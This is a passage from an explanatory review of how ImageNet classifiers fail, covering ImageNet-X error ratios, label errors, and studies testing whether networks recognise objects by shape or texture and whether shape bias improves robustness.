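Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined about 2,200 models, many of them collected by Taori and colleagues. In a plot of 209 of them, standard accuracy predicted factor accuracy well. Most models struggled with subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape. They did comparatively well on pose, pattern, background, colour, partial views and changes in lighting. The best models seemed to have closed the gap on style and on objects partly hidden by a person, but those findings rest on 44 and 60 images respectively.

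The type of model made little difference to this order. Error ratios were similar for supervised models trained on ImageNet or on more data, self-supervised models, and models with a robustness treatment. More training data raised accuracy across the factors, while the robustness treatments brought no significant improvement. Texture was a problem for both main architectures, with a ratio of 2.48 for a ResNet-50 and about 2.1 for the transformer. Vishniakov and colleagues later applied the same annotations to four newer models, and texture had the highest ratio in all four, including two CLIP models whose ratios were lower overall.

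The low ratio for pose means that photographs whose annotations are mainly about pose are easier than the average validation image, which already varies in many ways. The objects in these photographs probably look normal in most other ways, so the ratio doesn't show that turning an object upside down is harmless. Annotators ticked pattern for almost a third of the images, and more readily for clothing and home appliances than for dogs. A shirt with an unusual print is still obviously a shirt, so the low ratio for pattern is weak evidence about markings that suggest a different class, such as a leopard's rosettes on a cat.

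A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a large number of mistakes. The transformer makes about 8,000 mistakes on the 50,000 images, and only about 95 of them are on texture images. Correcting all 95 would raise its standard accuracy by only about 0.2 points. If its ratio for pose were 0.75, pose images would account for about 1,800 mistakes.

A rising ratio also does not mean that a model is getting worse. If a new version's overall error falls from 24% to 12% and its error on texture images falls from 50% to 30%, it gets many more texture images right, but the ratio of texture error to overall error rises from 2.1 to 2.5. A similar effect may explain why the ratios grew with model size in EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks.

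The factors that cause the most trouble also vary between groups of classes. The transformer had particular trouble with partly hidden snakes, while its mistakes on dogs were associated with other objects in the picture and differences between breeds. But dividing the data this finely leaves very small groups. For birds, the ResNet-50 had the same ratio, 11.9, for shape, object blocking and person blocking. A model with an 8.4% error rate on birds would get that ratio by missing every image in a group, even if the group contained only one. The published ratios for such small groups range from 0.0 to 13.4, and few deserve much weight.

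These results come from ordinary validation images and might not apply to shifted test sets. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that, across models, the error ratio for texture correlated strongly with results on ObjectNet (0.98), ImageNet-A (0.96) and ImageNet-R (0.93). But on ObjectNet, the correlations for subcategory (0.97) and shape (0.96) were almost as high. The correlations therefore don't show that texture matters more than the other factors, and a general difference between stronger and weaker models could produce all of them.

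Photographs of household objects provide more direct evidence. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, applied the ImageNet-X procedure to about 14,000 images from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures taken in homes around the world. Texture, occlusion and dark lighting were most strongly associated with the models' extra mistakes on images from poorer homes. Annotators ticked texture for 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes, so a factor that is rare in ImageNet can matter much more elsewhere. The team dropped style from the analysis because annotators had ticked it for five or fewer images.

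### Side effects of data augmentation

Developers often use data augmentation, which alters training images at random, for instance by cropping them, so that a network learns from more varied examples. To measure its effect, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained many ResNet-50 networks with the same optimiser, image order and number of passes through the data, varying only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed. Unlike a comparison of ready-made models, this experiment can show that the augmentation caused a difference.

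| Augmentation | What varied | Error ratio fell for | Error ratio rose for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Smallest permitted crop, from the whole image down to 8% of its area | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory, smaller objects |
| Colour jitter | Likelihood and strength of changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Colour, darker images, larger objects | Pose |
| Gaussian blur | Width of the blur | Texture, subcategory, colour | Pose |

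Some of these effects are expected. A network that trains on fragments of objects should cope better with partial views, and blur removes surface detail a network might otherwise depend on. There is no obvious reason why colour jitter should make pose harder. The effect was statistically significant but small, with the ratio for pose staying between roughly 0.78 and 0.82. For cropping, the paper's caption contradicts itself, describing the networks as both less and more robust to background.

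As the blur got stronger, the high error ratios for texture and subcategory fell towards 1, and the low ratio for pose rose towards 1. The fall for texture could mean that the network coped better with texture, or that strong blur made it worse at everything, including the easy images. All the ratios approach 1 as the overall error rate approaches 100%, so they can't distinguish these explanations on their own.

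Cropping also affects some classes more than others. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared networks trained with random crops with networks trained on a fixed central crop. On average, random cropping lowered accuracy on 12.3% of the classes. Accuracy fell by 22 points on "cassette player" and by 21 on "maillot" (a swimsuit). The "maillot" loss may be partly a labelling artefact, since Volkov and colleagues list "maillot" and "swimsuit" as near-synonyms in ImageNet. A network that switches from one name to the other loses accuracy in one class even if it recognises the garment just as well. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) therefore measures each class's accuracy twice, with the original labels and with labels that allow several right answers.

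### How far to trust the annotations

The published factors for each image come from one annotator, although several people reviewed a subset of the images as a quality check. Labels such as "different texture" depend on judgement, so a second person might have chosen different factors. The pattern label looks especially unstable. Annotators ticked it for 31% of the validation images but 57% of the training sample. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe the two sets as similar, but a gap this wide suggests that people used the label inconsistently, that the sets differ, or both.

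The results also depend on which images count as typical. A ResNet-50 selected these, so "unusual" means unlike the images that are easiest for that one network. If the three it selected for a class are all close-ups, an ordinary view from across the room counts as unusual. On the typical images, 115 models more accurate than the ResNet-50 averaged 99.4%, which shows that these images are easy for other good models too, but people might still choose different ones as typical.

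The factors are also spread unevenly over the classes, which can distort the ratios. Suppose that most texture images came from classes that the transformer gets wrong 25% of the time anyway. The ratio for texture would then be about 1.6 even if texture made no difference. Comparing texture images with other images of the same class would help check for this, but 283 images spread over 1,000 classes are too few.

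### Mistakes in the labels

The most serious alternative explanation is that the hard factors are common among images whose ImageNet label is wrong. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues raise this possibility. They compared the original labels with ReaL, an earlier relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models, and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models did poorly.

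Wrong labels could make a factor look difficult when it isn't. Using annotations from Volkov and colleagues, Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of the labels in the validation set are wrong. A perfect classifier, which always names the object in the picture, would therefore appear to make 11.1% errors. If, hypothetically, 25% of the texture images had wrong labels, its ratio for texture would be 2.25, although it had no difficulty with texture. The relabelled images cover the whole validation set, so researchers could now measure the real share of wrong labels for each factor.

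Guo found that 28% of the images a ResNet-50 gets wrong are mislabeled. If mislabeling were counted as a seventeenth factor, its error ratio would be 28/11.1, or about 2.5, almost exactly the ResNet-50's ratio for texture.

Wrong labels could also help explain why such different models fail on the same images. Of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers in Guo's test got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

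Label errors probably don't explain all the mistakes. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues scored the models with the ReaL labels, texture, subcategory and shape still came first in their plots, which appear to run from hardest to easiest. Object blocking and multiple objects moved well down the order. This makes sense because ReaL can accept more than one object in a picture as the right answer, including an object that blocks another.

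*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) instead sorts mistakes by how the model's answer relates to the image. Its categories include overlapping classes, missing labels and confusion between closely related classes. Together, the categories cover up to 95% of the best models' ordinary errors and up to 85% of the errors that remain when any valid label counts as correct. One category, images that are untypical of their class, makes up a larger share of errors as models improve. This suggests that unusual appearance accounts for more of the remaining errors once models stop making simpler mistakes.

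The shifted test sets also have label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 and at least 2,861 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch are wrong. They counted the images on which two strong models agree with each other but not with the label, then discounted that count by the rate at which such agreement is mistaken on ordinary ImageNet images. These minimums hold only if the models are no more likely to share a mistake on a sketch than on an ordinary photograph, which is doubtful.

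The share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A seems to be no higher than in ImageNet itself. Guo estimated it at 10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%, from a sample that one person labelled without seeing the official answers. Selecting images that a model fails on should raise the share, since a correct prediction counts as a failure when the label is wrong. After the ResNet-50 filtered the images, however, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which may have offset this effect.

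## Do classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape?

Photographs with an unusual texture had some of the highest error ratios in ImageNet-X for both convolutional networks and transformers. One possible reason is that classifiers identify objects mainly by texture. The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested people and networks on images like the cat with elephant skin. They concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. Later studies dispute both the test and the conclusion, although some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things.

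### The cue-conflict test

Small local details are enough to classify much of ImageNet. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image in small windows and cannot use the windows' arrangement. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right ImageNet class among its top five answers for 70.0% of validation images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This did not fit the usual view before 2018, that a convolutional network combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Ordinary networks might still classify images differently from BagNets.

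Geirhos and colleagues first tested images without texture. People recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings much better than the networks did. That comparison is hard to interpret, since networks trained on photographs may fail on drawings just because they are unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made the cue-conflict images, which look more natural.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, both spread evenly over 16 everyday classes. The texture was typically a patch of skin or fur for animals, and often many objects of the same kind for manufactured objects. All four networks in the study classified every photograph correctly, so they could recognise both cues before the two were mixed.

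Style transfer then merged an object photograph with a texture photograph. The method relies on the internal features of a trained network. If F_ik is the strength of feature i at position k in the image, the Gram matrix

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

measures how strongly features i and j occur together. Because it adds up all the positions, it keeps no record of where they occurred. The method adjusts the pixels of a new image until its Gram matrices match those of the texture photograph, while its features at each position stay close to those of the object photograph. There are 256 ways to pair a shape class with a texture class, and five images of each pairing make 1,280. In 80 of them the two classes are the same, so the analysis leaves those out.

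Ten people classified the images in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with the networks fairer. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds, but only 200 fits the stated length of a trial.) People then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and said there was no right or wrong answer.

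The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

For the cat with elephant skin, the answer "cat" counts towards n_shape, "elephant" counts towards n_texture, and "bicycle" counts towards neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four convolutional networks scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact also favoured texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. In a separate experiment, people told to ignore the shapes and click the texture class still showed a substantial shape bias.

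### Scores of other models

Some later models come much closer to people in how much they rely on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. This was the highest score for any vision model at the time. ViT-22B differs from a ResNet-50 in architecture, size and training data, so the score doesn't show which of these raised its shape bias. Larger models don't always score higher. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found a lower shape bias in a CLIP model with 8 billion parameters than in a related one with 5 billion.

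Convolutional networks don't always score low, either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured 50% for InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training reached 74%, while CMT-B, a transformer with some convolutional layers, scored only 30%. Scores also vary between studies. AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original experiment but 26% in this one, perhaps because the researchers used a different trained copy or a slightly different procedure.

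### Problems with the images

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the empty background, so a cue-conflict image contains much more elephant skin than cat. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this pushes networks towards the texture answer. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the effect by removing the texture from the background. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 models, about as much as it does with training on Stylized-ImageNet, although the models had not changed. In an early control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white. The networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly.

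The texture cue also contains some shape information. A picture of many clocks includes round outlines and hands, and style transfer can carry these over along with the colours. Kim and colleagues looked for this leakage by comparing models' accuracy class by class. Accuracy on the texture cue was correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images, but there should be little or no such correlation if the method separated the two cues cleanly. Accuracy on the shape cue was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the "shape" in these images consists mostly of local contours.

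Many of the images are hard for anyone to make out. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. On average they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Agreement between them was also poor for texture. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement as

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the share of pairs of answers that agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shape cues and 0.29 for the texture cues. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore come partly from textures that people could not identify.

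Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the response screen influenced people, because its icons showed the outlines of objects. The experiment in which people tried to ignore shape does not rule this out, since it used the same kind of screen.

Still, classifiers' low scores do not seem to depend entirely on style transfer. Heinert (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, extracted shape and texture with two image-processing methods that use no neural network, and found biases in classifiers that agreed with the earlier measures.

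### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one model names the shape class for 8% of the images and the texture class for 2%, while another names the shape class for 80% and the texture class for 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

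A model's shape bias can therefore rise without the model getting better at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, which makes a network smaller but damages its internal features. The networks' shape bias rose even though their accuracy on ordinary images fell. They also became worse at recognising both shape and texture when each cue was tested separately.

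Limiting the answers to 16 classes also makes networks look better at recognising both shape and texture than they are. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". When Kim and colleagues counted only the first choice among all 1,000 classes, convolutional networks named the shape for an average of 4% of images and the texture for 21%. With 16 classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. But the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 barely changed. It was 22% with 16 classes and 18% to 19% with all 1,000.

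### Removing one cue at a time

When an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, a network might give the texture class because the texture is more prominent, even if the network depends more on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured dependence directly, by weakening one cue at a time. They recorded the relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

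The researchers weakened fine texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Neighbours count for less if they are far away or have a very different colour. Fur and gravel become smooth, but a cat's outline against a pale wall stays fairly sharp because the cat's pixels and the wall's differ in colour and hardly affect each other's averages.

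To disrupt shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall form but leaves large parts intact, such as a head or a wheel. A 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts as well, leaving pieces about 37 pixels wide. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 everyday classes. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from an alphabetical list of written class names instead of icons. The table gives relative accuracy in per cent.

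| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| Swin, a newer transformer | 90.6 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 94.1 |

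The plain ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when small pieces of the image were shuffled. Shuffling preserved the texture within each piece, so a network that relied only on fine texture should have coped well with it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

Convolutional networks can also score higher when they are trained differently. Modern training, which runs for longer and alters the training images much more heavily, raised the same architecture from 28% to 62%, about level with the vision transformer. But newer methods don't always help. EfficientNet kept only 24%, even though its training included 300 million additional images.

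The finding is easier to reconcile with the cue-conflict results than the two papers' titles suggest, because the papers define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a recognisable outline. Burgert and colleagues define texture as fine, repetitive surface detail and would class the outline of a bottle as shape. A network that relies on small pieces of contour could easily classify a picture of a bear as "bottle" when pieces of bottle outline cover it. That network would have a texture bias by Geirhos and colleagues' definition but depend on local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition.

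### How clean is the removal?

To check their alterations, Burgert and colleagues compared each altered photograph with its original on four measures. Two measure texture, using the variation in brightness within small areas and the amount of fine detail in the image's frequency spectrum. The other two measure shape by comparing edges and changes in brightness at each position. An unaltered photograph scores 1 on all four. The bilateral filter reduced the average texture score to 0.52 but the average shape score only to 0.80. The 6 × 6 shuffle left texture at 1.00 and reduced shape to 0.18.

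By these measures, about half of the texture survived the filter but less than a fifth of the shape survived the shuffle. Even a network that depended equally on both cues would probably lose more from the shuffle. The gap between 80% and 28% may therefore exaggerate how much more the ResNet-50 depends on local shape than on texture. Stronger filters removed more texture but also damaged the outlines. A Gaussian blur, for instance, reduced texture to 0.35 and shape to 0.66.

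Shuffling also creates artificial edges, or seams, where the squares meet. The texture measures cannot show this extra detail because their maximum is 1. Burgert and colleagues estimated the damage from the seams by copying them from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. The seams did serious damage on their own, and the disorder added to it. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the plain ResNet-50 to 54%, and real shuffling reduced it to 7%.

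This control also helps test whether the modern ResNet-50 does better because it tolerates seams. Some modern training recipes paste rectangles from one image into another, which might teach a network to ignore seams. But with seams alone on the 8 × 8 grid, the modern ResNet-50 kept 55%, almost the same as the plain one. With real shuffling, the modern network kept 34% and the plain one kept 7%. Better tolerance of seams is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although practice with mixed-up images still might.

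The choice of photographs matters too. Most of the 800 were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so they were probably easy, and telling a cat from a truck does not require much surface detail. In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy averaged 62% with smoothed texture and 24% with local shape scrambled. Texture mattered more than in the 16-class test, though 88% of the classes still depended more on local shape than on texture. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall.

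### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50s on five collections each of everyday, medical and satellite images. Because the collections have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

On everyday photographs, scrambling the shape reduced performance the most. The medical networks depended more on colour, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which contain no colour. Smoothing the texture had a moderate effect on tissue and blood-cell images but little on retina and skin images.

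Networks trained on satellite images lost substantial accuracy on all five collections when the filter removed fine texture. They depended less on local shape than networks trained on everyday photos did, probably because a field or a residential area has no typical outline. They also relied on colour. Pretraining on ImageNet made them depend slightly more on shape and less on texture and colour.

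The cues a model relies on affect which shifts are likely to make it fail. Reliance on colour could help explain why tumour detectors that score well on standard tests sometimes fail at a hospital that stains its tissue differently. A network that classifies satellite images may favour texture simply because texture distinguishes the classes.

### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows a model one cue at a time and checks how easily the model recognises it. The test uses ten classes that people identify mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each class has 300 images.

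For a shape image, software cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it takes patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. They also agreed with each other much more than they did on the cue-conflict images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

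The score is the mean reciprocal rank of the right class among all of a model's answers:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

Here N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i, where 1 is the model's top answer. If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Unlike plain accuracy, sensitivity gives partial credit for a near miss. Each model gets one score for shape and another for texture. Dividing the shape score by the sum of the two gives a preference comparable to shape bias.

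| ImageNet-trained model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9-pixel windows | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture, even though it usually gives the texture answer when they conflict. The adversarially trained version has by far the highest shape bias in the table but is worse than the ordinary one at recognising both shapes and textures. The modern recipe greatly improved shape sensitivity but barely changed shape bias. That recipe comes from the same set as the one Burgert and colleagues tested, so two very different methods detected an improvement that the cue-conflict score did not reflect.

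Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that were more accurate on ordinary images tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Earlier studies, which used cue-conflict scores, disagreed about which cue makes a model accurate. Among convolutional networks with different designs, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the image region that can influence a single feature (correlation 0.94). These networks also differ in other ways, so the larger region may not be the cause.

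The validation of REFINED-BIAS is less convincing than the agreement between people on it. Kim and colleagues judged the test partly by whether its results matched their expectations. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to have no effect. REFINED-BIAS gave this pattern, but the tests from the cue-conflict study and from Burgert and colleagues did not. This result supports REFINED-BIAS only if the expectations are correct.

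The pattern also depended on the choice of classes. On classes without a clearly dominant cue, none of the four kinds of training had a significant effect, but adversarial training did. Even with the chosen classes, the preference score compares different objects, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so it may partly measure how well a model recognises particular objects. White contours on black also look unlike the training photographs, and the texture images may still contain traces of shape.

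### Rearranging the whole object

The shape images in REFINED-BIAS contain both small contours and the overall form, so a model can score well without using the whole object. Doshi and colleagues isolated the overall arrangement with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces in different positions. For example, the same pieces can form a wolf or an elephant, so a model cannot tell the two animals apart from the pieces' textures and local contours.

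A diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, generated the pictures. At each step, the program estimated how to make the picture look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other, then combined the two estimates. The test has 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal. A vision model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

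A ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, and a supervised vision transformer got 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and text, got 77.8%, even though the two transformers had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% for the supervised one and 75.0% for SigLIP). DINOv2, which learns without labels, scored 61.1% in one version. The best models did almost as well as people.

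Rearranging the pieces also changes what lies on either side of each join, and a model might get the answer from those local clues alone. Doshi and colleagues tested three BagNets, which can use such clues but not the overall arrangement. These models got between one and four of the 72 pairs right, so the joins alone are of little help.

In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues restricted which image patches could exchange information in the middle layers of DINOv2. The configural shape score fell sharply when patches could exchange information only with their neighbours, but hardly changed when they could do so only with distant patches. The same restriction had less effect on the supervised transformer, whose score was already low.

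Across the 86 models, the configural shape score, measured on the anagrams, correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Adversarial training and training on Stylized-ImageNet both raised shape bias considerably but raised the configural shape score little or not at all. The configural shape score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with how far a model relies on the object instead of the background (0.76 compared with 0.32).

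The test has only 72 pairs, so a score of 77.8% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. All the classes are animals. The pictures are computer-generated paintings, so a model trained on varied web images might do better partly because it is more familiar with paintings. The test also requires the right answer twice, so a model that is generally weak on these pictures will score low even if it uses the arrangement.

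A model with a low score may still have information about overall shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether the internal features of recent transformers distinguish an object from its background. In several models, simple classifiers using those features worked just as well when textures were randomised. These included supervised models, so a network can contain shape information whether or not its final answer depends on it.

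### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

The tests give such different results for the ResNet-50 because they measure three different things. Preference is which cue determines the model's answer when two cues conflict. Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses without a cue, and sensitivity is how well it recognises a cue on its own. The table shows results for ordinary ResNet-50s, though the studies did not all use the same trained copy.

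| Quantity | Test | Result for an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Cue-conflict images | 22% shape, 78% texture |
| Reliance | Weakening one cue | Loses 20% of its accuracy without fine texture and 72% with local shape scrambled |
| Sensitivity to each cue | REFINED-BIAS | 0.56 for shape, 0.57 for texture |
| Sensitivity to overall arrangement | Visual anagrams | 17% of pairs correct |

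These results would all make sense if the network recognised objects mainly from small pieces of contour and surface, and made little use of how the pieces fit together. Such a network could often identify an hourglass from its contours, yet still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet name the object that matches the texture much more often than people do. The way these images were made exaggerates the difference. The evidence does not support the claims that such networks recognise objects by texture alone or that convolution makes a preference for texture unavoidable.

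## Does relying more on shape make a model more robust?

Besides measuring the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to prefer shape, and it handled most image distortions better. They attributed this to its use of shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Later experiments reproduced many of the gains but suggest a different explanation.

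### Training on repainted photographs

The training set for this experiment, Stylized-ImageNet, contains every ImageNet photograph repainted in the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434. A network first converts the photograph into feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at every position. Suppose that a map X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the painting's map for the same feature has mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′. The method replaces X with

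X′ = σ′ · (X − μ)/σ + μ′

and a second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. The formula stretches and shifts each map as a whole, so strong features stay in place and a cat keeps its outline, but its surface takes on the colours and brushwork of the painting. One cat may get thick blue strokes and the next one pencil hatching, so texture is of little use for identifying the class. A BagNet with 9-pixel windows, trained and tested on these images, had the right class among its top five answers only 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50.

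Training only on the repainted images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also classified more images correctly than an ordinary ResNet-50 under nearly every distortion tested, including noise and changes in contrast. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

But its accuracy on ordinary photographs was much lower, so Geirhos and colleagues trained another network on both kinds of image and fine-tuned a copy of it on ordinary photographs. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) later tested all four networks on corrupted photographs and sketches.

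| Training images | Standard accuracy | Shape bias | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 22% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Stylized only | 60.18% | 81% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Both | 74.59% | about a third | 46.9% | 29.7% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ordinary | 76.72% | about 20% | 43.6% | 26.9% |

Shape bias doesn't easily explain the results for corrupted images (ImageNet-C). The network with by far the highest shape bias got slightly fewer of these images right than the ordinary one, partly because it was less accurate in general. It did keep a larger share of its standard accuracy (66% against 54%). But the network trained on both sets did best on corrupted images, and its shape bias was only about a third.

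The fine-tuned network was slightly more accurate on photographs than the ordinary network, although its shape bias was no higher. Longer training may account for some of that gain, because Geirhos and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained it for 45 passes through the combined images and 60 more through the photographs. They also used the networks as the basis for object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. The detection score was 70.7 with the ordinary network and 75.1 with the fine-tuned network, but 70.6 with the network that had the strongest shape bias.

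Sketches fit the shape explanation better. The network trained only on stylized images got the most sketches right, despite its low standard accuracy.

### Separating shape from stylization

Repainting training images makes their texture uninformative, but it also makes the images much more varied, and that variety can improve robustness on its own. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects with edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the contours in a photograph. These remove texture without adding variety of style.

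Mummadi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 20 ImageNet classes. One was an ordinary network for comparison. The others trained first on altered images, then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. In some networks, the researchers also randomised the mean and spread of internal features to further discourage the use of texture. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences on corrupted images don't simply reflect general accuracy. The table counts the networks' answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and these counts determine the shape bias.

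| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

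Training on edge maps greatly increased shape bias but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Repainting the edge maps then raised that accuracy by almost ten points. The network trained on blended images did best of all, although it had the lowest shape bias of any network trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization helps because it is a strong form of data augmentation, and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

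Part of their argument depends on how they count shape bias. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs because it gave more shape answers (46 against 34). By the usual ratio, the stylized network ranks higher because it gave only two texture answers. A shuffling test supports their ranking. When they cut photographs into 16 squares and rearranged the squares, the edge-map network got 28% right and the stylized network 36%, counting only photographs that both had recognised intact. Under either ranking, edge maps raised shape bias without improving robustness.

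In another experiment, they retrained only the numbers that scale and shift the ordinary network's feature maps, using one type of corruption at a time. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%, although the network's filters had not changed. This suggests that ordinary training already produces features that survive blur, but that the network gives them too little weight. The method is not a practical defence, because it requires training on the same corruption used in the test.

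### Forty-eight ways to train one network

Results from a small network with 20 classes might not be representative. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, which in the main analysis used no images from outside ImageNet. The training methods included data augmentation, adversarial training, self-supervised learning and modern training recipes.

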